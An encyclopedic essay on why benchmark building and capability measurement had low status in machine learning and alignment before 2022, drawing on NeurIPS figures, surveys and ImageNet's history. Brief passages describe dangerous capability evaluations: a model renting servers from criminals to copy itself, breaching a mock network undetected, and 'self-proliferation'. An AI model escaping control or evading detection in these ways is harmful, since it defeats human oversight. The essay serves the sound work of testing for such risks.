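# The low status of capability measurement in machine learning and AI alignment research before 2022

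## What is capability measurement, and how can its status be judged?

Capability measurement means finding out, by a reproducible procedure, what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. It ranges from scoring a program on a set of labelled photographs to checking whether a language model, a system that produces text, could help someone break into a computer network. According to several later accounts, this work had low status before 2022, and researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, got little credit for building benchmarks or testing models for hazards. Few people in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, made it their main work. Whether these accounts are right depends a good deal on the kind of test and the kind of status in question.

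### Benchmarks, evaluations and tests for hazards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs released in 2009, each photograph has a label naming the object in it, and a program's score is the share of labels it guesses correctly. Researchers call the best published score at a given time the state of the art. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, add that a dataset and a metric become a benchmark only when a community adopts them as a shared framework for comparing methods, so a set of test questions that nobody else uses is not a benchmark, however good it is.

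Raji and colleagues trace the practice to the 1980s, when IBM and DARPA, the American military's research agency, promoted a "Common Task Framework" in speech recognition and machine translation. Competitors all attempted the same prediction task using public training data, and a referee scored their entries. Researchers who used to update their results twice a year could now check an idea every hour. This was possible partly because, as *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes, a benchmark test runs without direct human intervention.

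An evaluation is a test procedure designed to answer a stated question about a system. For example, to find out whether a coding assistant writes worse code for beginners than it is able to write, a tester can ask it for the same function many times, sometimes after showing it a sample of professional code and sometimes after a beginner's, and compare the number of bugs. An existing benchmark might supply the programming problems, but the tester needs the comparison between the two conditions to answer the question.

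In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, a July 2024 podcast interview, Beth Barnes told Filan that a benchmark is "usually just a data set". Barnes heads research at METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Her team's evaluations are protocols, designed by working backwards from a threat model, a concrete story of how something very bad might happen. In one such story, a model finds computers on which to run copies of itself. The team asks what the model would have to do, such as finding criminals who will rent it servers while a government tries to prevent that. They turn the activity into a task that a computer can run repeatedly, then look for shorter and cheaper tasks that can stand in for it. Every step loses some realism, since testers cannot let a model commit real crimes. The protocol also includes a trial run on a separate set of tasks, to remove failures unrelated to ability,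 and checks for signs that the measurement has gone wrong.

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines "evaluations" broadly, as any systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, so a benchmark is one kind of evaluation. The narrower sense is more useful for history because it separates people who built benchmarks from people who set out to answer a question about risk.

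Hazard testing, usually called red-teaming, is testing a system for harmful outputs, misuse or failures, before or after release. For example, a few people might spend a week trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) contrasts red-teaming with benchmarks, whose test cases mostly stay the same, whereas red-teamers adapt to the particular system they are testing. However, a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is unlikely.

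A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a system could do something that would enable severe harm, such as hacking or acquiring resources. A tester might give a model access to a mock company network with a known security hole and watch whether it finds the hole, gets in and avoids detection. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) list nine such capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation", the ability to escape and keep copies of itself running. They separate what a model can do from what it is inclined to do, which "alignment evaluations" test. They count harm as extreme if it involves at least tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. When they wrote, researchers already had tests for bias, toxicity and truthfulness, but very few for harm on this scale. Hazard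 testing can therefore have a long history before 2022 even if dangerous capability evaluation had barely begun by then.

### What counts as a measurement

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a broader definition in *Measuring and forecasting risks*, a 2021 call for grant proposals to which Barnes contributed. He defines a measurement as any reproducible quantity, or set of quantities, associated with a phenomenon of interest. Examples include accuracy on a benchmark, a curve that plots accuracy against model size, and the accuracy with which a simple classifier can read some fact off a model's internal state. Human raters can also turn many subjective judgements into measurements. The coding-assistant test described above comes from the same document.

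Steinhardt also listed what does not qualify as measurement: a single anecdote, a thought experiment, a theorem, and a method that improves performance. This excludes the performance-improving methods that made up much of machine learning's output. It also excludes the theorems and thought experiments typical of alignment theory, the part of alignment research that proceeds by mathematics, philosophy or conceptual argument. In hazard testing, one alarming transcript from a red-teamer would not qualify, but making a hundred attempts by a set procedure and reporting how many succeed would.

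He cared about the distinction because researchers had not yet put many of the most important risks into a measurable form. In June 2021, in Imbue's podcast episode *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley* (2021), he called himself "really obsessed with this idea of measurement" and explained the point by analogy. He argued that regular heat waves and fires eventually make climate change hard to deny, but that one would want to act before then. He thought subtler measurements make earlier action possible and had also prepared people to find the extreme weather convincing when it came.

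Steinhardt's definition covers more than capability measurement. A researcher may plot accuracy against model size to understand how learning works, rather than to find out what the finished system can do. Collecting and labelling training data is even less closely related to capability measurement, because it need not measure anything. Even if machine learning undervalues data work, that may be weak evidence about the status of benchmark building, and weaker evidence about the status of tests for dangerous capabilities.

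### Two research communities

Machine learning researchers work in universities and companies, and they present their work mainly at large conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Reviewers decide which papers to accept, and NeurIPS opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks only in 2021. Researchers also post papers online before review. Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI, says that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter already. He is quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article about how AI safety research drifted away from academia. Online attention now competes with conference acceptance as a source of status, but young researchers still need papers and citations that a hiring committee will recognise.

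The alignment community, which here means mainly people who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, is much smaller. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded its oldest institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), around 2000. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. Other alignment researchers worked at DeepMind, OpenAI, or small non-profits. Much of the money came from one philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Many of these researchers published on the web forum LessWrong and on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, an author must win the trust of existing members, and a professional job in alignment is not enough. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* identifies four channels through which the community developed and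 spread its ideas: career advice and forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A researcher could become well known in this community without passing peer review.

Relations between the two communities were cool. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". Some people belonged to both communities, such as Steinhardt, who in 2021 published at ICLR and wrote a call for proposals on catastrophic risk. But the incentives differed enough that evidence about the status of measurement in either community does not apply to the other. For example, a NeurIPS reviewer who disliked benchmark papers had no influence over what MIRI worked on.

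### Signs of status

Status is the esteem and reward that a community gives to a kind of work. It can only be judged indirectly, from conference places, citations, prizes, jobs, grants, the number of people doing the work, and what researchers say about it.

Conference records are public and dated, so they are good evidence of whether reviewers accepted work on capability measurement. They can still be ambiguous. A separate track for benchmark papers might mean that the organisers value them, or that main-track reviewers kept rejecting them.

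Citations are easy to count, but a high count doesn't necessarily mean high status. Anyone who reports a score on ImageNet will normally cite it, so the count measures use, and a heavily used tool can earn its makers little respect. Fame is also very unevenly spread. Raji and colleagues open by observing that AI researchers tend to "valorize a small collection of influential benchmarks". Someone deciding in 2019 whether to spend a year building a test could not have judged from ImageNet's fame how the makers of an average benchmark fared. Prizes are a clearer sign of esteem, because committees intend them as an honour, but they are rare.

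Jobs and headcount show what institutions will pay people to do full-time. If a laboratory employs forty researchers and none of them tests models, the laboratory may have a low opinion of testing. It may also have no model worth testing yet, or it may have had no applicants because the work is dull.

Grants show what funders want, which may differ from what researchers want. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events that one forum author compiled in 2026, puts Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety at $1.19 million in 2015 and $43.2 million in 2017. But $30 million of the 2017 figure was a single grant to OpenAI for general support, so it is weak evidence of how the funder valued any particular kind of research. In the same dataset, interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, drew about 37 times as much attention in papers as its roughly $1 million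 of itemised grants would predict, while AI governance received more money than its publications would predict. Part of the interpretability gap probably exists because companies that pay their own staff to study models don't issue grants for that work.

The dataset needs careful handling. It places the founding of MIRI in 2005, about five years later than Transformer does. Its account of dangerous capability evaluation begins in 2022, with the group that became METR, but this is weak evidence that nobody did such work earlier. The author logged only nine events for 2005 to 2013, compared with 82 for 2024 to mid-2026 even with grants left out, and warns that the counts reflect how densely he or she collected events.

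Researchers' own statements are the most direct evidence of measurement's status, but also the most biased. In 2021 Steinhardt called test accuracy "a very limited metric" as a criticism of his field. But he had chosen to work on measurement, and people who choose a subject tend to think others neglect it. A statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when a benchmark builder admits receiving plenty of credit.

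### Recollections after 2023

Hindsight makes such statements even harder to use. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023. People who describe the earlier period now know that testing later became important, so they may see as neglect what people at the time considered a reasonable choice among uncertain options.

In their 2024 conversation, for example, Filan told Barnes that ImageNet had set a whole field on its course, yet the field seemed to treat benchmarks as a side project or "something of an afterthought". He added that his impression might reflect selection bias, because he paid more attention to people worried about existential risk. Barnes blamed the problem largely on tedium. She said that building a dataset means organising people and checking for stupid errors, which most researchers would rather not do, and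 that they get "a reasonable fraction of the academic credit" for releasing a dataset without that work. Taken literally, her claim is about 2024. It also doesn't quite describe low status, because on her account researchers do get credit for a dataset, just not for the extra work of making it good.

Recent papers make broader claims. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says that machine learning "has historically overlooked the importance of evaluation practices", citing 2025 work by Weidinger and colleagues that is also retrospective. In November 2021, Raji and colleagues had nearly the opposite worry about one form of evaluation. They thought researchers relied far too much on a few benchmarks. Both views can be right, if the field was devoted to scores and careless about what they meant, but only the 2021 paper is evidence of what someone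 thought at the time. Documents from 2022 are nearly as good as evidence, though some of their authors were already arguing for change.

The definition of a benchmark has also shifted. In 2021 Raji and colleagues described a benchmark as a framework for "the comparison of methods". In 2025 *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* adapted their definition, and the phrase became "comparing AI models". Comparing methods helps a researcher choose an algorithm, while comparing models is closer to finding out what particular systems can do. So when an author writing before 2022 praises or disparages benchmarks, one has to check which kind of comparison the author meant before counting the remark as evidence about capability measurement.

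## How was work on datasets and benchmarks rewarded in machine learning?

The most specific evidence of low status comes from NeurIPS, which opened a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. The track's two chairs, Vanschoren and Yeung (2021), gave their reasons in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*. They wrote that recent conferences had accepted fewer than five papers a year that mainly proposed a new dataset, and only about ten more a year that systematically compared algorithms across many datasets.

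### Benchmark papers at NeurIPS

NeurIPS accepted 1,898 of 9,467 submissions in 2020, according to its fact sheet (NeurIPS 2020). If the chairs' figures hold for that year, papers proposing datasets and papers comparing algorithms across existing datasets together made up at most 0.8% of accepted papers. The share would be about 1% for 2019, when NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers. These percentages overstate how many papers introduced a new test, because a paper that compares ten algorithms on thirty existing datasets adds no dataset. By the same figures, fewer than one in 380 papers accepted in 2020 proposed a dataset.

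The chairs gave round numbers, did not explain how they counted, and were arguing for a new track. They also did not say how many dataset papers were submitted, so we can't tell whether reviewers rejected them or authors didn't submit them. Authors could publish elsewhere, as the makers of ImageNet did at CVPR, a computer vision conference. The chairs may also have counted papers that introduced both a method and a dataset as method papers. The 0.8% therefore covers only papers published at one conference, where, according to the chairs, most people worked on algorithm design.

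According to Vanschoren and Yeung, a state-of-the-art result on one of a handful of popular datasets helped a paper get accepted. Evaluations on less familiar real-world data were "often harder to publish", so the field devalued them. The chairs blamed this difficulty partly on reviewing rules written with algorithms in mind. If they were right, a track with different rules should have attracted many papers quickly.

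The NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track accepted 174 of 484 submissions (36%) in 2021, its first year, according to Vanschoren and Yeung (2021), *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*. The main track accepted 2,334 of 9,122 submissions (25.6%) that year, according to Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2021 Statistics*, a third-party count. Papers from the new track made up about 7% of those accepted across the two tracks.

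The number of submissions probably matters more than the acceptance rate. The deadlines were 4 June and 23 August 2021, and a large dataset can take years to build, so many of these projects must have been under way before the track existed. The earlier scarcity of such papers at NeurIPS therefore does not show that nobody wanted to do the work. The higher acceptance rate is harder to interpret because the track had its own 548 reviewers and criteria, and authors chose to submit to it. It does not show that main-track reviewers had been unfair.

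A separate track does not automatically give work on datasets and benchmarks equal standing. NeurIPS put the track's 2021 papers in separate proceedings and included the track in the main proceedings only from 2022, according to its *Datasets and Benchmarks* page. By 2026, the NeurIPS website listed a call for "Evaluations & Datasets", a name that puts evaluation first.

Many of the papers the track accepted did not measure capabilities. The chairs estimated that 55% of the papers introduced new datasets, 20% benchmarks, and 25% both, so roughly 78 of the 174 contained a benchmark. Vanschoren and Guyon's later selection of papers from the track includes a database linking the spread of wildfires to its causes and a set of driving data for self-driving cars. It also includes MATH, which does measure a capability, by testing how well models solve mathematical problems. Using 174 as a count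 of researchers measuring what AI systems can do would exaggerate their number several times over.

Awards are limited evidence of how the field valued benchmarks. In 2020 NeurIPS gave its three best-paper awards to the paper that introduced the language model GPT-3, a paper on learning in games, and a paper on approximating matrices. Its award for lasting influence went to a technique for running training in parallel. None of these papers is mainly about a benchmark, but if fewer than one in a hundred papers is, four awards would usually include no benchmark paper by chance.

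### Data work outside the conferences

Vanschoren and Yeung began their first post by citing *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021). For that paper, a Google Research team interviewed 53 AI practitioners between May and July 2020, for about 75 minutes each. Twenty-three were based in India or worked mainly on projects there, 16 in the United States, and 14 in East and West Africa. More than half worked at startups and only nine in academia. The interviewees were building systems for purposes such as diagnosing cancer, spotting crop disease, assessing loans and predicting where poachers would strike. The team found them through developer communities, professional networks and personal contacts, so they are not a random sample of the field.

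The interviewees consistently said that work on models brought prestige and promotion, because papers about models gathered citations, which helped people win jobs and research residencies. Improvements to datasets were hard to track and rarely rewarded. Clients and funders were reluctant to pay for careful collection and labelling, and some practitioners tuned their models mainly to impress clients at demonstrations. The remark in the paper's title came from an interviewee who worked on healthcare in India.

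Sambasivan and colleagues also measured how often neglect of data caused "data cascades", chains of problems that start in the data and grow worse downstream. In one case, developers trained an eye disease detection model on clean images, and it failed in use when images had small specks of dust on them. Of the 53 practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a project.

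The 92% is the share of interviewees who had run into data trouble, not the share who thought data work lacked prestige. The paper attributes that view to "many practitioners" and gives no number. The closest figure is the 32.1% of interviewees who reported a cascade that arose from conflicting rewards, for example when data collectors and developers wanted different things. The share was 57.1% among interviewees in Africa and 12.5% (two of sixteen) among those in the United States. These figures concern friction between partners on a project, so they don't directly measure what machine learning researchers admire.

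The study supports the claim about capability measurement only indirectly, because it is about data work in applied AI. Its interviewees gathered and cleaned data to make products work in settings such as clinics and forests, not to build tests for other researchers. Some of the findings even count against the claim. Practitioners had no good measures of data quality and fell back on the accuracy of the whole system, so they and the people paying them focused on the model's score. An improved model could earn credit partly because the improvement could be measured.

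Benchmark projects, like cancer projects, need people to collect examples, label them and throw out the bad ones. If this work earns little credit on a cancer project, it may earn little on a benchmark project too, though the interviews cannot confirm this. *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (Sambasivan, 2021) recommended remedies that would have helped people on both kinds of project, such as rewards for maintaining datasets and conference tracks open to empirical work on data. The paper came out on 4 June 2021, the day of the new NeurIPS track's first deadline.

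### What language researchers thought of benchmarks

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language, directly about benchmarks. The survey ran in May and June 2022 and covered 327 people who had each co-authored at least two papers at the field's main family of conferences in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified.

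Of the respondents who took a side, 88% agreed that the field "focuses too much on optimizing performance on benchmarks". This view was more common than respondents realised. When Michael and colleagues asked them to guess how many others would agree, their average guess was 65%.

The statement that 88% of the surveyed NLP researchers agreed with was about chasing benchmark scores, so it doesn't prove that they looked down on benchmarks themselves. Someone who thinks colleagues waste their time on half-point gains on an old test may be especially grateful to a person who builds a better one. Another question in the survey makes this reading plausible. Asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, 33% chose "problem formulation and task design", more than chose bigger hardware and datasets, better algorithms, or better ways of collecting and labelling data.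 Formulating the task is a large part of designing a benchmark. Some respondents did doubt that benchmarks could measure what matters. Only 36% agreed that text-only tests could, even in principle, show how well a model understands language.

Only 12% of respondents expected task design to be the most popular answer. The mismatch matters because, as Michael and colleagues point out, young researchers may avoid a topic they think important if they believe the community doesn't value it and reviewers will reject it. Researchers could therefore be discouraged from building benchmarks even though many of their colleagues respected the work. The survey had no questions about careers, so this is a guess, but it would explain how researchers could complain privately about benchmarks while still competing on them in public.

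The sample leaned towards people who might be expected to have strong views on the matter. Americans made up 58% of respondents, compared with 35% of members of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body. Among respondents, 73% were academics, more than a third had heard about the survey through Twitter, and 27% had recently worked on "resources and evaluation", a category that covers datasets and tests.

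That category is also why the NeurIPS figures do not apply to NLP. Michael and colleagues took their list of subfields from the tracks of NLP conferences in 2021 and 2022, so dataset papers in NLP had an established category by then. Overall acceptance rates at these conferences were similar to those at NeurIPS. ACL accepted 778 of 3,429 submissions in 2020, or 23%, according to Chai, Schluter and Tetreault (2020), in *ACL2020 Program Co-Chairs Report*. This overall rate does not show whether dataset papers were accepted more or less often than other papers.

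### ImageNet's reception

ImageNet shows that work on benchmarks could be rewarded, but its early history is often cited as an example of neglect. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, had the idea in 2006, when most of her colleagues were working on algorithms rather than data. The dataset she planned "seemed ludicrously large to most of her colleagues", according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. At Princeton, she was an assistant professor with limited resources. Kai Li, a senior colleague and expert in computer systems, championed the project "when few others did", according to Princeton University's *In the hallways of Princeton*. Kai Li's student Jia Deng became the lead author of the first ImageNet paper.

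Fei-Fei Li's memoir gives the fullest first-hand account. In passages quoted in *李飞飞的移民史和 ImageNet 的诞生史*, a reader's review on the Chinese book site Douban, she describes two years on "the knife-edge of our finances" before ImageNet was ready. CVPR accepted the paper in 2009, but it was "relegated to a poster session", which she calls the project's most consequential setback. The journalist Dave Gershgorn, quoted in Deep Dojo's *The Story Behind ImageNet*, says the team handed out ImageNet-branded pens to attract interest.

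This is weaker evidence than it sounds that benchmark builders had low status. A poster at CVPR is still an accepted paper at a leading conference. Gershgorn reports that the sceptics doubted whether more data would lead to better algorithms. That idea looked unpromising at the time, and they might have been just as sceptical of an algorithm that needed millions of photographs. According to Princeton University's account, Deng recalled that many computer scientists were then interested in using data to index and retrieve information on the internet instead.

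The accounts also come from those who benefited from ImageNet's success. Gershgorn's version relies on Li's recollections, the memoir is her own, and Princeton has an interest in being seen to have backed her. People who succeed after early rejection tend to dwell on the rejection. The makers of datasets that disappeared have left no memoirs, and nobody would have written about ImageNet's poster session if it had disappeared too.

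ImageNet gained recognition within a few years. The neural network AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won the 2012 ImageNet competition so clearly that Gershgorn dates the AI boom to the announcement of the results. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017), a retrospective set of slides on ImageNet, lists two Google Scholar citation counts under the project's impact, 4,386 and 2,847.

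Still, Shunyu Yao observed in *The Second Half*, a 2025 post on the history of AI research, that ImageNet has less than a third as many citations as AlexNet, the method that won its competition. The gap is far wider for the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, whose main benchmark was WMT'14, a translation benchmark from a 2014 workshop. Yao put the workshop report at about 1,300 citations and the Transformer paper at more than 160,000. He concluded that the field had treated evaluation as secondary, though necessary for getting papers published.

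The ratio exaggerates the difference in reward. Researchers cite the Transformer when they use it for images, proteins or computer code, where a translation test is irrelevant. ImageNet's citations may also be split, since Li and Deng listed two counts, and the comparison with AlexNet depends on whether they are added together. Most importantly, Yao compared benchmarks with the most successful methods ever tested on them. Thousands of other methods ran on ImageNet, and most received less than a third of AlexNet's citations. Yao didn't compare a typical benchmark with a typical method, which would be necessary to find out whether building a benchmark was a worse use of a year than inventing a method.

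### A few winners

An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems makes the strongest case that machine learning respected benchmarks. It argues that competition on leaderboards "has been the main way machine learning advances", and that ImageNet reliably helped researchers build better models for nearly a decade. More than 15,000 papers have used CIFAR-10, a much smaller dataset of tiny images, in their evaluations.

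But these facts are about using benchmarks rather than building them. A researcher could earn credit for one of those 15,000 papers by scoring well on CIFAR-10 without having built a test, and the popularity of CIFAR-10 gave later researchers a reason to use it again instead of trying a new dataset.

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how unevenly researchers spread their use over the available datasets. They took their data from Papers With Code, a public catalogue linking papers to the datasets they used, and grouped papers by task, such as face recognition or sentiment analysis. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, the measure that economists use for inequality of income. If a task has n datasets and researchers used dataset i a total of xᵢ times, with an average of x̄ uses per dataset, then

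G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

which Koch and colleagues multiplied by n/(n−1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if papers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use a single one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. A task with five datasets would have that value if, out of every hundred uses, the most popular dataset had 56 and the others had 22, 12, 6 and 4. Allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, though the trend was weaker in NLP.

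Koch and colleagues excluded from these figures any dataset that nobody but its makers had used. Going unused by others is one of the most likely outcomes for a new benchmark, so the spread of rewards was wider than 0.60 suggests.

A new dataset also had to compete with famous ones from other tasks. In the median computer vision community, researchers borrowed about 72% of the datasets they used from a different task, compared with about 27% in NLP. Image generation was an extreme case, with only 7.5% of papers evaluating on datasets made for that task. Most communities created more datasets than they imported, but used the new ones less than the imported ones.

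More than half of the 43,140 recorded uses involved datasets from twelve institutions, most of them elite and Western. Koch and colleagues suggest a "Matthew effect", in which successful benchmarks and the institutions behind them gain ever more standing. They also give less troubling reasons for this concentration. Large datasets are expensive, some depend on privileged material such as medical records, and researchers need to agree on a few benchmarks to compare results. A few successes and many failures are therefore close to inevitable in any task.

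Papers With Code relies on volunteers and automated searches, and it covers recent work better than older work. The sources documenting these problems also overlap. Emily Denton co-wrote both the paper by Koch and colleagues and the one by Raji and colleagues, and commented on the post announcing the NeurIPS track, where the Koch paper was published. The statements that this work was undervalued are therefore not all independent evidence. The overlap doesn't undermine the Gini coefficients, which anyone can recalculate from the published data.

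The rewards for work on datasets and benchmarks were therefore more like a lottery than uniformly low, though some people had much better odds than others. A team at one of the twelve institutions could reasonably hope that others would adopt its benchmark, and ImageNet showed how large the reward could be. A researcher elsewhere had fewer than five places a year to aim for at NeurIPS, faced a well-known rival dataset in most tasks, and might well find that nobody used the result. A method paper was a gamble too, but its author could at least use an existing benchmark to show that the method worked. For the typical benchmark builder, "low status" fairly describes the rewards before 2021, at least at NeurIPS. The evidence for NLP is too thin to say.

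It is less clear how much this applies to finding out what AI systems can do. The Max Planck essay points out that models rank in roughly the same order on different datasets, while their scores do not carry over, and it concludes that the main product of machine learning benchmarks is rankings. But someone who wanted to know how often a system would make a serious mistake needed a score that stayed accurate outside the test, and even the most celebrated benchmarks had not become famous for providing one.

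## Why was building benchmarks treated as service work?

Service work is work that others depend on but do not credit as an intellectual contribution. Nearly every new method in machine learning needed a benchmark to show that it worked, yet people who built benchmarks typically got little credit at NeurIPS. People in the field have blamed several things, including reviewing rules, funding agencies, tedium and taste, but the evidence is strongest for the reviewing rules.

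### Reviewing rules written for algorithms

Suppose that in 2019 three researchers finish a benchmark that tests whether language models can find contradictions in long contracts. It took them eighteen months. Two law firms supplied the contracts, lawyers marked the contradictions, and the firms' licence requires the files to stay on a university server. The researchers test five existing models, find that all do badly, and submit a paper to NeurIPS.

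The first problem for researchers who submitted a dataset to NeurIPS was double-blind review, in which reviewers and authors do not know each other's names. A dataset was harder to anonymize than a proof. A reviewer who opened a dataset of contracts, for example, would see where the files were stored and who licensed them. If the researchers withheld the files, reviewers had to judge a test they had not seen. Vanschoren and Yeung, the chairs of the 2021 datasets track, wrote that reviewers often cannot assess datasets double-blind.

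The reviewers also want a new technique. Lipton and Steinhardt write in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that peer review in machine learning "places a premium on technical novelty", and that a typical conference paper takes a problem, presents an algorithm and reports experiments. The contracts paper has no algorithm, and it has no state-of-the-art result because the test is new and nobody else has a score on it. The low scores may also count against it. The models may have failed because the task is hard or because the lawyers' answers are wrong, and guidelines written for algorithms give a reviewer little help in finding out which.

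A shrewd supervisor would tell the three to add their own model, preferably an elaborate one, that beats the other five. Lipton remembers getting similar advice early in his doctorate, when an experienced postdoc told him that a paper needed more equations because reviewers tend to take them as a sign of technical depth, even when they are hard to follow. With a sixth model, the contracts paper might well be accepted, but as a method paper with a dataset attached. Such repackaging may partly explain the scarcity of dataset papers at NeurIPS.

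The three might also decide never to build another benchmark. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* quotes Koch and Peterson's explanation of why researchers avoided untested methods. When only state-of-the-art accuracy wins high-status publication, they argue, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". Building a new benchmark is even riskier, because there are no earlier results on it to beat.

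Chance in peer review adds to the risk. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, and one committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted. If they had chosen at random, the figure would have been 77.5%. An unlucky rejection matters less to someone who writes three quick papers a year than to a team that spent eighteen months on one dataset.

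The rules for the 2021 track dealt with most of these problems. Reviewers would know who the authors were. Authors had to document how they had collected the data, what it contained and how they would keep it available. The chairs also invited audits of existing datasets and analyses of existing systems on new data, so the contracts paper would have qualified without a sixth model. But its authors would have taken on duties that researchers publishing an algorithm did not have, such as maintaining the files and dealing with anyone who complained that the data violated their rights.

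Although this explanation comes from the people who ran the track, and the track received 484 papers in the first year after the rules changed, it is incomplete. Vanschoren and Yeung called the guidelines only part of the cause. ACL, the leading NLP conference, also hid authors' names, and NLP had an established category for dataset papers by 2021, so anonymity cannot have been the main obstacle. Lipton and Steinhardt wrote their article for a debates workshop at ICML in 2018, said they were not offering a balanced view, and gave no figures on what reviewers accepted. It is also hard to say whether rules that favoured algorithms lowered the prestige of benchmarks, or whether the people who wrote the rules already thought that algorithms were the real research.

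### Tests supplied by a funding agency

If researchers did see building benchmarks as service work, one possible reason is how American agencies organised research on speech and translation. In the 1960s John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, reviewed past spending on machine translation and judged the field prone to "glamor and deceit". He thought researchers were falling for attractive theories of language that did not produce good translations. American research on machine translation almost stopped for decades.

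In the mid-1980s AI was in another funding slump, and Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, needed to show that speech recognition was worth paying for. According to *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, Wayne had the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) create shared speech datasets and graded his programme by researchers' scores on them. One dataset from the programme, TIMIT, contained 6,300 recordings from 630 speakers and reached researchers on a CD-ROM in December 1988.

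This was the Common Task Framework in practice. NIST, acting for the funder, prepared the test and checked the answers, and the researchers' job was to raise the score. The computational linguist Kenneth Church, quoted in *Datasets*, says that Wayne's idea made the project "glamour-and-deceit-proof" and let funders measure progress over time. The test was partly a tool of oversight, so researchers may have seen writing one as no more prestigious than auditing the programme's accounts.

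*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) reports interviews with senior and retired NLP researchers, who recalled an earlier period of "patient money", when DARPA asked for no deliverables. Researchers showed small demonstrations, and one interviewee described the performance metric of the time as "Oh my God it does that?" The same interviewee summed up DARPA under Anthony Tether, who became its director in 2001, as "show me the metrics". People who first met metrics as a condition of funding might well find it hard to see designing a metric as creative science, though this is an inference.

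MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, suggests that the habit outlasted the agency programmes. NIST had collected the handwriting of about 2,000 Census Bureau employees and 500 high school students. Burges, Cortes and LeCun mixed the two groups, then scaled and centred the digits. LeCun and other colleagues introduced the resulting dataset in a 1998 paper meant to showcase a learning method. That paper has more than 30,000 citations, but the exact procedure for turning NIST's images into MNIST was lost, and in 2019 two other researchers had to reconstruct it by matching images. The field probably would not have lost the specification of an equally popular algorithm.

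In a later example from biology, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for a model that had far outperformed its rivals at CASP, a recurring contest in predicting protein structure. No CASP organiser shared the prize, but this is weak evidence of their status because a Nobel Prize can have at most three recipients.

The history of agency tests explains why researchers came to think of progress as a better score, but it does less to explain why some of them gave so little credit to the people who built the benchmarks. If the tests had caused the low status, speech and language researchers should have looked down on benchmark builders most, because they had the longest experience of the tests. Yet NLP conferences had a category for datasets and tests when NeurIPS did not, perhaps because long exposure to organised testing had taught NLP researchers to respect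 it. By the 2010s, academics were also building famous benchmarks such as ImageNet themselves.

### Tedious work and quick datasets

Building a good test takes skill, but the skill was hard to demonstrate. Researchers could show that an algorithm was better by pointing to a higher score, but they had no agreed way to show that a test was better. The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems says that benchmarks grew out of common sense and intuition, and that researchers never worked out the methodology because benchmarks seemed to work without one. Machine learning researchers put test data on the internet and used it repeatedly, although statisticians advised keeping it locked away.

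Finding the mistakes in a test is also dull work, Barnes told Filan in 2024, and a new dataset is by default "broken in a bunch of dumb ways". She complained that people make strong pronouncements based on poor data. For example, someone might announce that a model lacks theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, based on a dataset in which "20% of the answers just seem wrong".

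Her remark that a researcher gets "a reasonable fraction of the academic credit" just for releasing something explains how such datasets come about. Suppose it takes t months to assemble a dataset and another v months to check it properly, and that an unchecked dataset earns a fraction f of the credit that a checked one would. Skipping the checks then earns more credit per month whenever

f > t / (t + v)

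If a dataset takes four months to assemble and another eight to check, a researcher can build three unchecked datasets in the time needed for one checked dataset. A researcher who cares only about credit would do better to skip the checks if an unchecked dataset earns more than a third as much credit as a checked one. These numbers are invented, but an unchecked dataset could easily earn more than a third. The threshold also falls as checking takes longer, so the temptation to skip it is greatest for the tests that need the most care.

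Haste also affects the choice of questions. Barnes said that people building a test quickly pick material they can scrape off the internet or have workers label fast. Models often master this material before they can do the task the test was meant to measure, so the test looks solved too early.

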